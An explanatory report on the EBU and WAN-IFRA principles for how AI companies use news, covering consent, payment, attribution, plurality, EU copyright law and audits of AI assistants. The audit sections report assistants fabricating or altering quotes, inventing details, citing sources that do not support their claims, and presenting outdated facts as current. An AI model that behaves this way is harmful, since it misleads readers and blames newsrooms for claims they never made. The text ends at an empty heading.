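# The EBU and WAN-IFRA principles on News Integrity in the Age of AI

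## Who issued the principles, and who has endorsed them?

News Integrity in the Age of AI is an initiative of two media associations, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA). On 5 May 2025 they published five principles on how companies that develop artificial intelligence should use news. Since November 2025 they have campaigned for the same five points with the media association FIPP, under the name FACTS IN : FACTS OUT. The principles list what news organisations want from AI companies and have no legal force. Their endorsers also come from the news industry.

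The associations worry most about AI assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity that answer questions in their own words. A growing minority of people get news this way. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German international broadcaster DW, cites a Reuters Institute survey that put the share at 7% of online news consumers in 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gives the institute's 2026 figure as 10% of respondents.

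In brief, the five principles ask for:

1. Consent: AI tools use news only with the authorisation of the originator, the organisation that produced it.
2. Recognition: companies that benefit from news fairly recognise its value.
3. Accuracy and attribution: people can see and reach the original source behind an AI-generated answer.
4. Plurality: AI tools draw on the full variety of news media.
5. Dialogue: technology companies work with news organisations on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

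### Two associations with different members

The EBU is a Geneva-based alliance of public service media, which are broadcasters with a public remit, such as the BBC, ARD or Radio France. At the launch it had 113 member organisations in 56 countries and 31 associates on other continents, according to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). The members run nearly 2,000 television, radio and online services in 153 languages and reach more than a billion people.

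WAN-IFRA represents the press, which is mostly privately owned. It says its network consists of 3,000 news publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs, and that its members also include 40 publishers' associations, which together represent 18,000 publications in 120 countries.

Public broadcasters and private publishers compete for the same audiences online and have different sources of funding. They had not always worked together on AI. When 27 organisations released a set of Global Principles for AI in September 2023, News Media Europe (2023) described the organisations as representatives of news, entertainment, magazine, book and academic publishing. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, lists WAN-IFRA and FIPP among the signatories, but not the EBU.

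Public broadcasters and commercial publishers share a complaint about AI assistants. Luis Jiménez of Eurovision News, part of the EBU, argued in July 2026 that AI companies are placing themselves between newsrooms and audiences, which hides bylines and editorial principles. This hurts broadcasters as much as newspapers, since both depend on people knowing whose reporting they are reading. Commercial publishers also worry about lost income. The principles address the shared complaint through attribution and the loss of income through recognition of value.

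Acting together also gives news organisations more bargaining power, since a single newsroom has little influence over a company the size of Google or Microsoft. "We can make this work – but only together," said Ladina Heimgartner, WAN-IFRA's president, at the launch. For the same reason, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and Sky News have since formed a British alliance, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). In an open letter quoted in Manx Radio's *Sky News forms consortium to drive push for AI standards*, the coalition complained that AI developers had scraped and reused its members' work with no common standards for permission or payment. A writer in the Columbia Journalism Review, who is also a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, remarked that such collegiality is rare between outlets at opposite ends of the political spectrum.

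The EBU and WAN-IFRA do not campaign together on everything. At a side event of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the EBU asked the Dialogue to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI governance frameworks, a request that would not help WAN-IFRA's private publishers.

### How news gets into an AI answer

News reaches an AI assistant's answers by two routes, training and retrieval. Several of the principles work differently on each.

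A developer first trains the language model inside an assistant on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Software predicts each next word in the collection and adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is off. A news article in the collection shifts those numbers very slightly, as do millions of other documents. Models sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but nobody can generally trace a statement in an answer back to one article. The collection contains nothing about events after the developer closed it.

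Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. The assistant searches the web, fetches some pages, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text. The software has the pages' addresses, so it can display them as links. The links do not guarantee a correct answer. The model may garble a report, blend two reports, or fill a gap with something from its training, and a linked page may not support the sentence beside the link.

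For a publisher the practical differences are large:

- Permission for training has to come before the developer gathers the text, because taking one article's influence out of a finished model is very hard. Permission for retrieval remains a live question, since the assistant needs access to new pages every day.
- An AI company can count how often it retrieves an article, which gives the two sides something to base a payment on. Training offers no such count.
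- When a newsroom corrects a story, an assistant that fetches the page again can pick up the correction. A trained model keeps what it absorbed until the developer trains it further or replaces it.
- A demand for visible sources is realistic for retrieval. For training, existing technology can seldom meet it.

### From a webinar to a campaign

Before the principles were issued, the EBU and the BBC used the name News Integrity in the Age of AI for a February 2025 webinar for public service media. That month the BBC also published research on errors in AI assistants' answers to news questions, and at the webinar Peter Archer, its programme director for generative AI, invited other broadcasters to join the next phase. The initiative then involved only public broadcasters, and all five speakers listed in the EBU's announcement, *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, came from the BBC or the EBU.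 The programme covered the research, the big technology companies' investments, and the EBU's plan for supporting its members on AI.

Private publishers joined three months later. The EBU and WAN-IFRA presented the five principles in Kraków on the second day of the World News Media Congress, WAN-IFRA's annual gathering, which drew more than 950 editors and executives from over 60 countries, according to WAN-IFRA's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). The two associations took a friendly tone and offered the principles as material for a joint code of practice with technology platforms. Heimgartner said that generative AI could become "a catalyst for trust" if the rules ensured fair play.

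The tone had hardened by September 2025, when Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, and Vincent Peyrègne, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, had an article for newspapers to reprint for World News Day. The day, 28 September, is a yearly campaign for journalism that WAN-IFRA's World Editors Forum runs with the Canadian Journalism Foundation and Project Kontinuum (Jordaan, 2025, *World News Day*). The Manila Bulletin, a Philippine daily, reprinted the article as *You deserve the truth, not AI's interpretation of it* (2025).

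Corbin and Peyrègne (2025), in *World News Day*, turned the principles into "five clear requirements". They called unsanctioned scraping theft. They replaced the May text's call for fair recognition of the value of news with a demand that AI tools compensate its creators. Their demand on consent was narrower than the original. They told developers not to train AI systems on news without permission, while the May principle covers any use in generative AI "models and tools", and so includes retrieval. They addressed retrieval under transparency, asking for clear citations and links whenever AI-generated content draws on news sources.

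In October the EBU and the BBC published a larger study, in which journalists from 22 public service media organisations found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions. The FACTS IN : FACTS OUT campaign followed on 6 November, according to WAN-IFRA's news listing. Its name condenses Peyrègne's remark in InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* that if assistants take in facts from trusted news providers, facts must come out at the other end. The campaign reworded the five principles more bluntly but kept their order and subjects. FIPP, which had been only an endorser in May, now led the campaign with the two founders.

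### The endorsers

Four associations endorsed the principles at the launch. The table lists them with the two issuers and one later supporter, and includes the sizes the EBU gave in May 2025.

| Association | Part in the initiative | Whom it represents | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Issued the principles | Public service media, mainly in Europe | 113 members in 56 countries, 31 associates |
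| WAN-IFRA | Issued the principles | News publishers worldwide | 3,000 companies; 40 associations with 18,000 publications |
| FIPP | Endorsed in May 2025; co-leads the campaign since November 2025 | Magazine publishers at its founding in 1925, now media owners and content creators generally | No figure |
| North American Broadcasters Association (NABA) | Endorsed in May 2025 | North American broadcasters | No figure |
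| Alianza Informativa Latinoamericana (AIL) | Endorsed in May 2025 | Television stations in the Americas, the Caribbean and Spain that share news content | 22 stations |
| Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU) | Endorsed in May 2025 | Television and radio broadcasters in its region | More than 250 members in around 70 countries and regions |
| Arab States Broadcasting Union (ASBU) | Declared support by June 2026 | Arab broadcasters | No figure |

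NABA represents some of the largest commercial media companies. Its members include Fox, Paramount and NBC Universal, along with the public broadcaster PBS, the Associated Press noted in The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news*.

Broadcasting unions from several regions discussed the initiative in Prague in late June 2026, at the time of the EBU's General Assembly. There the president of the Arab States Broadcasting Union (ASBU), Mohammed bin Fahd Al-Harithi, "reaffirmed" the union's adoption of all five principles, according to ASBU (2026). He wanted practical steps that member unions could take, and cooperation with AI companies rather than confrontation. An undated World Broadcasting Unions statement on AI and news integrity, which the ABU published, ends with a note that ASBU abstains. The abstention applied to that statement and does not cancel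 ASBU's support for the principles.

Vatican media have covered the campaign sympathetically, but that coverage is not an endorsement. In January 2026 the Vietnamese website Nhip Cau Tam Giao reposted a Vatican News article by Alessandro Gisotti as *International media call for transparency from AI companies*. Gisotti set out the five principles with evident approval and noted that Vatican Radio is a founding member of the EBU, but he reported no separate endorsement by Vatican Radio or any other Vatican outlet. The Vatican's link to the principles is therefore through Vatican Radio's EBU membership.

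### Did "thousands" of media join?

The EBU and WAN-IFRA's May 2025 announcement names six associations and no individual newsroom that signed. It opens with the claim that thousands of public and private news media had joined the initiative, a number the Associated Press attributed to the group. The announcement's later statement, that the six organisations "represent" thousands of public service media and private publishers, is the accurate one.

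Nearly all of the thousands of outlets come from WAN-IFRA. The EBU's 113 members, AIL's 22 stations and the ABU's roughly 250 members add up to fewer than 400, and some broadcasters may belong to more than one union. WAN-IFRA's 18,000 publications are the largest group, but also the furthest removed from any decision to endorse. A local paper in that total belongs to a national publishers' association, which belongs to WAN-IFRA, which wrote the principles. The paper's inclusion therefore doesn't show whether its editor agrees with the principles or has even heard of them.

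According to WAN-IFRA, more than 1,000 news brands in 111 countries took part in World News Day 2025, a campaign for journalism in general. Taking part did not commit them to the five principles, so the figure is not a count of endorsers.

The campaign relies on the number of organisations that endorse it. Corbin said in November 2025 that the EBU hoped AI companies would address the problem urgently if enough organisations endorsed FACTS IN : FACTS OUT. Backing from associations shows that the industry's representatives on every continent support the principles, but it is weaker evidence of what individual publishers would do, such as refusing an AI company access to their pages.

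An organisation can endorse the principles simply by writing to the campaign and sharing its logo, according to FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN*. The organisers also ask supporters to circulate the BBC and EBU study, seek dialogue with regulators and technology partners, and use a hashtag. At a Radiodays Europe conference, speakers from the EBU and Radio France presented the study, and the audience was invited to endorse on the spot, as Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* recounted. None of these steps obliges a publisher to withhold content or give up a licensing deal that lets an AI company use its work. Endorsements also don't bind AI companies, however many there are. The joint code of practice that the associations proposed in Kraków could bind those companies only if they agreed to it.

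## What does each principle ask of an AI developer?

The five principles have two official wordings, the original from May 2025 and the campaign's version from November 2025. Both are very short and include no definitions. The table compares them using the texts that the EBU and FIPP published.

| Principle | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The originator must authorise any use in "Generative AI models and tools" | The originator must authorise any use in "AI tools" |
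| Recognition | Third parties that benefit must fairly recognise the value of "up-to-date, high-quality news content" | Third parties that use "trusted news content" must recognise its value |
| Accuracy and attribution | The original news source must be "apparent and accessible to citizens" | The original source must be "visible and verifiable" |
| Plurality | Using the plurality of news media "will deliver significant benefits" for AI tools | AI systems "should reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem" |
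| Dialogue | "We invite technology companies to enter a formal dialogue" on standards | Technology companies "must engage openly with media organisations" on standards |

The November version is mostly stricter than the May one. In May, the principles described plurality as a benefit to AI companies and dialogue as an invitation. Both are now demands, although plurality is still the mildest of the five because it uses "should" where the others use "must". A few changes loosen the requirements, since sources no longer have to be accessible and the dialogue no longer has to be formal.

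### Consent

Under the first principle, a developer would need authorisation from each news organisation before adding its articles to a training collection, and could not treat a publisher's silence as consent. It would also have to exclude copies of unauthorised articles on other websites, which is harder because people often repost news. For retrieval, the assistant would have to check a current list of the publishers that have agreed before using a page.

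The change from "Generative AI models and tools" to "AI tools" extends the principle to software that only sorts or ranks news, but makes it less clear whether the principle covers training. Without the word "models", a developer could argue that it doesn't, because a model in training isn't yet a tool. The campaign probably didn't intend to exclude training, since its heading for this principle is "No consent – no content" and the September 2025 version by Corbin and Peyrègne dealt specifically with training.

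The word "originator" causes a more practical problem. Suppose a regional newspaper runs a news agency's report and adds two paragraphs of its own. The agency produced most of the text, but the newspaper controls the web page, including the settings that specify whether AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may access it. If the newspaper has a licensing deal and the agency has refused one, the agency's refusal should probably count under the principle, but the developer's software can detect only the newspaper's permission. To solve this, publishers would have to attach a record of ownership to each article, or agencies would have to settle the matter in their contracts with newspapers.

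### Recognition

It isn't clear whether recognition means payment. The May text uses the phrase "fairly recognized". Corbin and Peyrègne demanded compensation in September, but in November the campaign went back to "recognised" and moved the word "fair" into the heading. The wording supports a developer who claims to comply by displaying a publisher's name and logo, but also a publisher who replies that fair recognition of value means money.

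If it does mean money, a company could pay per use for retrieval, but for training the two sides would have to agree on a lump sum.

The November text also changed when the obligation applies. In May it applied when news was used "to benefit third parties", so a company that loses money on its assistant might have argued that it hadn't benefited. The obligation now applies to any use by a third party, but only of "trusted" news, and the text doesn't specify who decides which news is trusted.

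### Accuracy and attribution

Both versions require AI developers to show the source, but neither has a sentence requiring answers to be accurate. The May version says that accuracy "matters", and the November version mentions it only in the heading "Accuracy, attribution, provenance".

So no principle expressly requires an assistant to preserve the original meaning of a report, even though distortion is the campaign's main complaint. According to the campaign's appeal, as FIPP published it, AI systems often "alter, misattribute or strip context from trusted journalism". Corbin and Peyrègne came closest to a rule when they wrote that people are entitled to know if information "differs from the original". But that is a right to be told about a change, and an assistant could respect it while still making the change. The demand for faithful answers therefore rests on the complaint about distortion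 and on a broad reading of "accuracy". The BBC and the EBU read it broadly in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which lists "lack of fidelity to sources" among the accuracy failures.

Fidelity to a source can also conflict with accuracy. If a newspaper misreports a vote count, an assistant can repeat the error faithfully or depart from the original by correcting the figure from another source. The principles don't specify which the developer should prefer, or whether the publisher, the user or an outside assessor makes the final decision.

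For each claim an assistant retrieves, the developer would have to show the source's name and a link beside it, and check that the linked page supports it. Developers can seldom do this for claims that come from training, so one that took the principle literally would have to make its assistant search for every news question instead of answering from the model's memory.

"Verifiable" is in some ways a higher standard than "apparent", because a user must be able to check the answer against the source. A link to a newspaper's home page would make the source apparent but wouldn't let the user check the answer. Paywalls also make checking harder, because a user without a subscription can see the name of the source but can't read the article. The phrase "accessible to citizens" in the May text made publishers partly responsible for that problem, but the November text omits the phrase.

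### Plurality

The fourth principle changed the most, from promotional language to a demand. In training, a developer would have to collect news from many countries and languages, and correct for the dominance of any one group. In retrieval, it would have to examine how its software ranks pages, since the top few results largely determine what an answer contains.

There is no agreed way to measure success. Counting outlets is easy but misleading, because ten newspapers may share an owner or run the same agency report. A developer could instead count owners, countries, languages or political leanings, but each count would give a different result. It would also have to choose whether to measure each answer or thousands together. The number of sources an answer needs depends on the question, since one good local source is enough for a changed bus route but not for a war.

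An AI system that literally reflected the global news ecosystem would also reflect its propaganda outlets. Corbin and Peyrègne avoided this by asking that AI tools amplify "pluralistic, independent, public interest journalism", which means somebody has to decide which outlets qualify.

### Dialogue

A company could meet the fifth principle, which calls for talks with media organisations, just by attending meetings. The text sets no forum or timetable for the talks and no consequence if they fail. It also doesn't specify which media organisations count, so a company that talks to the EBU may have done nothing for a small publisher outside any association.

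Even so, this principle is important because the two sides could use joint standards to settle questions that the other four leave open. A transparency standard might require a developer to list the news sites in its training data and to report regularly how often its assistant used each publisher's pages in retrieval. An accuracy standard might give newsrooms a way to report errors. SPUR, the British publishers' coalition, is pushing for its own standards.

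### One election answer under all five principles

Suppose a user asks an assistant who won yesterday's regional election. The assistant finds three reports:

- A public broadcaster, which has given permission, reports that the governing party won 51 of the 100 seats.
- A national newspaper with a licensing deal carries an agency report that the opposition leader has conceded.
- A local paper, which has refused permission, reports that officials will recount one seat, which the governing party won by 40 votes.

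The assistant combines them and answers that the governing party has won and the opposition has conceded, but that the majority depends on a recount. Although this is a good answer, it breaks the first principle.

1. Consent: the assistant has to drop the local paper's report, and the recount goes with it unless another authorised source mentions it. The developer should also find out whether the newspaper's deal covers the agency's text.
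2. Recognition: the newspaper's deal presumably settles what it is owed. The broadcaster gave permission, but the principle doesn't determine whether it should also get a fee or only a credit. The agency may have a claim too.
3. Accuracy and attribution: the assistant links the seat count to the broadcaster and the concession to the newspaper. The developer also has to make sure that the model doesn't fill gaps with the previous election's results from its training. Each remaining sentence is now correct and has a source. The answer as a whole still misleads, because the user will think the majority is safe.
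4. Plurality: the only local outlet is gone. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the developer measures single answers or the assistant's overall behaviour.
5. Dialogue: talks can't repair tonight's answer, but they could produce a rule for the next one. An assistant might, for example, tell users that some local coverage is unavailable to it, or show a plain link to the local paper without summarising the report.

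### Conflicts between the principles

In the example, requiring consent reduced both plurality and accuracy. The effect would be larger if many publishers refused. Assistants would then rely on the outlets that had agreed, which aren't necessarily the best ones, since publishers of propaganda have a strong incentive to agree.

Permission doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The same model writes from licensed and unlicensed pages, and it can garble both.

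Publishers can reasonably reply that the right to refuse permission lets them set conditions on quality. A newspaper might require prominent links, fast correction of errors, or no summaries of election results while votes are still being counted, and it can end the deal if the company doesn't comply. Without that right, it can only complain. On this view, publishers would use consent to enforce the accuracy principle.

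The strength of this reply depends on publishers' bargaining power. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticises a recent legal opinion on AI and news for assuming that publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. A large newspaper group may get the conditions it wants. The local paper in the example can refuse, but an AI company that can answer most questions without its articles has little reason to offer terms. Conditions on quality for small publishers would probably have to come from joint standards, under the fifth principle.

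### Prior permission and the EU's opt-out rule

EU copyright law starts from the opposite default. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. Rightsholders who object have to opt out. Under the first principle the developer has to ask, while under Article 4 the publisher has to object. (In the United States the dispute is about fair use.)

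The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers AI training. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian operator of news sites complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to write Gemini's answers. In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, considers the training questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. He adds, for completeness, that the Article 4 exception generally permits training.

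*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers need lawful access, so they can't take text from pirate sites or get around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website, and thinks even a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

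Retrieval comes under a different rule, the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the directive. In Szpunar's view, an assistant can infringe this right by accessing an article unlawfully, for instance by getting past a paywall, or by giving an answer that recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where the user no longer needs the original. Anyone can still report the facts. The table compares this with the first principle.

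| What the developer does without asking | Acceptable under the first principle? | Lawful on Szpunar's reading of EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on freely available articles whose publisher has not opted out | No | Generally yes |
| Trains on articles despite a valid opt-out | No | No |
| Retrieves a free article and gives only its facts | No | Yes |
| Retrieves a free article and follows its wording closely enough to replace it | No | Probably not |
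| Gets past a paywall to retrieve an article | No | Probably not |

In the election example, the assistant could therefore mention the recount in its own words, provided the local paper's page was open to it. The user would get the full picture without the paper receiving anything in return. Szpunar did side with publishers on one important point, rejecting Google's argument that putting an article online for free implies permission for chatbots to reuse it (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) noted that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees for publishers' content, which would also bring EU law closer to the second principle.

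The press publishers' right does little for accuracy. The example Like Company gave was a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo reported that the summary described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the summary probably did not infringe. An assistant that invents details copies less of the article, so an inaccurate summary can be legally safer than a close one. Szpunar (2026) acknowledged in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of AI's consequences.

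Some experts prefer the EU's opt-out approach over requiring prior permission. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, argues that opt-out spares AI companies from licensing every piece of content while rightsholders keep control of their work. Biga also warns that countries with restrictive rules will lack AI models that understand their own culture and language. This warning is an argument against the consent principle on grounds of plurality. It is a serious concern for small languages, though Meta has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

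The case for opt-out is weaker if opting out doesn't work. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, told the European Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. Biga also wants standardised, machine-readable reservations of rights.

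In late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a common signal that websites can use to opt out of AI training. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, cautions that the announcements left out important context, including the work on a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force began nearly two years earlier. Its effect on retrieval will vary. Cornelißen describes the signal as covering training only, but Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also apply to Gemini's retrieval. Websites that now opt out at Microsoft through two older settings, NoArchive and NoCache, will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

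As of early December 2026, the opt-out rule is still in force but under review. In March, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission has since held a consultation on possible copyright measures, including for AI, which was due to close on 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Szpunar's opinion, delivered the same day, doesn't bind the court. The judges are now deliberating and have set no date for a judgment.

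## How badly do AI assistants distort the news?

The FACTS IN : FACTS OUT campaign draws on a finding that 45% of AI assistants' answers from mid-2025 had a significant issue, meaning a flaw that could materially mislead the user. Much of that figure comes from missing or wrong sources, while 20% of all answers contained serious inaccuracies. In 2026, newer models did well on simple factual questions but much worse when the question contained a mistake.

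### The BBC's first study

The BBC ran its first test in December 2024 (Elliott, 2025, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*). It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025).

Reviewers found significant issues in 51% of the 362 AI assistant answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Gemini had the highest rate, at more than 60%, and Perplexity the lowest, at just above 40%. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotes sourced from BBC articles differed from the original or didn't appear in it.

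The BBC tested only how AI assistants handled its own work. It promised to repeat the test and suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations.

### How the EBU and the BBC tested four assistants

Broadcasters ran a second, much larger test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. For this test, 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries put questions to the same four assistants in 14 languages.

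The organisers took 30 core questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They favoured questions on which most participants had published something, and didn't try to trick the assistants. Each prompt began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, for example "Use NPR sources where possible", because the participants wanted to see how the assistants handled their journalism. They used the free versions of the assistants with default settings between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted the blocks for the test.

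In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to optional local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts and direct quotes right?
- Sourcing: do the sources that the assistant provides support its claims?
- Opinion and fact: can the reader tell them apart?
- Editorialisation: does the assistant add a value judgement and make it look like the broadcaster's?
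- Context: does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer?

For each criterion, the journalist recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A minor slip that wouldn't materially mislead anyone counted as "some issues". The 45% figure includes every answer with a significant issue on at least one of the five criteria.

### What the journalists found

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Overall, 81% of answers had at least one issue, significant or minor.

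The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues. The column on quotes covers only answers that contained a direct quote.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

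Gemini's 76% comes mostly from sourcing problems. It had the fewest serious factual errors of the four assistants, but 42% of its answers contained no link to a specific page. In 54%, it made claims about its sources, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", that were wrong or that the user couldn't verify. The researchers suspect that Gemini responded to the opening request by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, people who don't ask for a particular broadcaster may see fewer of these problems. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue drops from 45% to about 34%.

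Some of the factual errors were basic. On 28 May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died more than five weeks earlier. Copilot made the same mistake when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked, even though its answer gave the date of Francis's death.

Other errors are harder to spot. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both numbers in ChatGPT's answer come from the source, but using 219 as the total instead of 29 lowers the share from 86% to 11%.

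The assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving or disputed stories. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Serious inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on that measure. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, which may have made the later results look worse. The second round also had fewer breaking stories, because 22 organisations had to agree on the questions well in advance, and this may have made its results look better.

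### What a good answer looks like

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which came out with the study, sets out the accuracy standard that the third principle lacks. A good answer has four components:

1. Accuracy: names, numbers and dates are right and up to date, and quotes match the source word for word.
2. Context: the user gets the relevant facts and viewpoints, and learns how certain they are.
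3. Opinion and fact: the assistant separates the two and names whoever holds the opinion.
4. Sourcing: key claims come with relevant sources that the user can open and check.

The Toolkit lists 38 ways AI assistants can fail, 14 of which involve sources. One is faulty logic, as when Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to GPB, he hadn't given one.

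Refusing a legitimate news question and sounding too confident both count as failures, so an assistant has to answer and admit what it doesn't know. This is difficult for current assistants. They refused only 0.5% of the study's questions and, according to several broadcasters, rarely expressed doubt when they answered.

The Toolkit doesn't set a pass mark. The study says the question of what is "good enough" is likely to become more pressing as assistants improve, but doesn't answer it.

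### Is 45% a fair figure?

The 45% figure is too high as a measure of false or misleading news. The title of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) applies that figure to misrepresentation, but the 45% includes correct answers that lacked a link, which don't misrepresent anything. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is a better measure of factual errors. Other answers misled by leaving out context, so the share that misled people about the news is probably somewhat higher than 20%.

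The study includes sourcing because users can't check an answer without sources, and a false "according to the BBC" makes the BBC look responsible for a claim it never made. These are real harms, and the third principle is partly about them, but they differ from the harm of reporting a wrong death toll.

The graders also had an interest in the result, since they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one company over another, but not from marking AI harshly in general. Project teams at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, which should have removed some unfair marks, but nobody outside the project regraded the answers. The share with significant issues ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the authors accept that differences in grading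 probably contributed.

The journalists also didn't grade news articles or search results by the criteria they used for the assistants' answers, so the study can't show whether someone who asks an assistant ends up worse informed than someone who uses a search engine. The authors acknowledge that newsrooms make the same kinds of mistakes, but add that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them.

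Parts of the design favoured the assistants. The questions were straightforward, few concerned breaking news, and the assistants could read sites that normally block them.

The results are also old, from when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The researchers noted that several assistants had changed before the report came out, and that grading by hand is too slow to keep up with such changes. They tested free versions because most people use them and because they thought access to accurate news shouldn't depend on paying.

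In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No third round seems to have followed. Advanced Television still used the 2025 figures when it covered the EBU's appeal at the UN in July 2026.

### Newer models

Other researchers have tested more recent models. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each question asked for a detail from a BBC News article of the same day, in one of six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.)

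This is good news about factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that the 45% has fallen. Multiple-choice questions can't test whether an assistant invents quotes or omits context, and the answer options make the questions easier. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. When they added a small false detail to questions from the US and Canada, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. This weakness matters in ordinary use because people often misremember the news.

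The chatbots averaged 79% in Hindi, compared with about 90% in the other languages, mainly because they failed to find the right article. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot gave 10% from an English-language industry site, while the BBC's Hindi article had reported 7%. An assistant that answers in a language but takes its news from sources in another therefore doesn't do enough for plurality.

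Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in practically none. GPT-5 and Claude probably linked to the BBC so rarely because it blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the blocks. Claude nevertheless answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, presumably using other sites. The blocks may have kept the BBC's pages out of Claude's answers, but Claude still answered questions about the BBC's stories without crediting it.

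For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the independent British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions on civic information to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims around topics such as asylum support. But some answers presented outdated information as current, as ChatGPT had done with the pope, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, likewise warned that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

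### Propaganda

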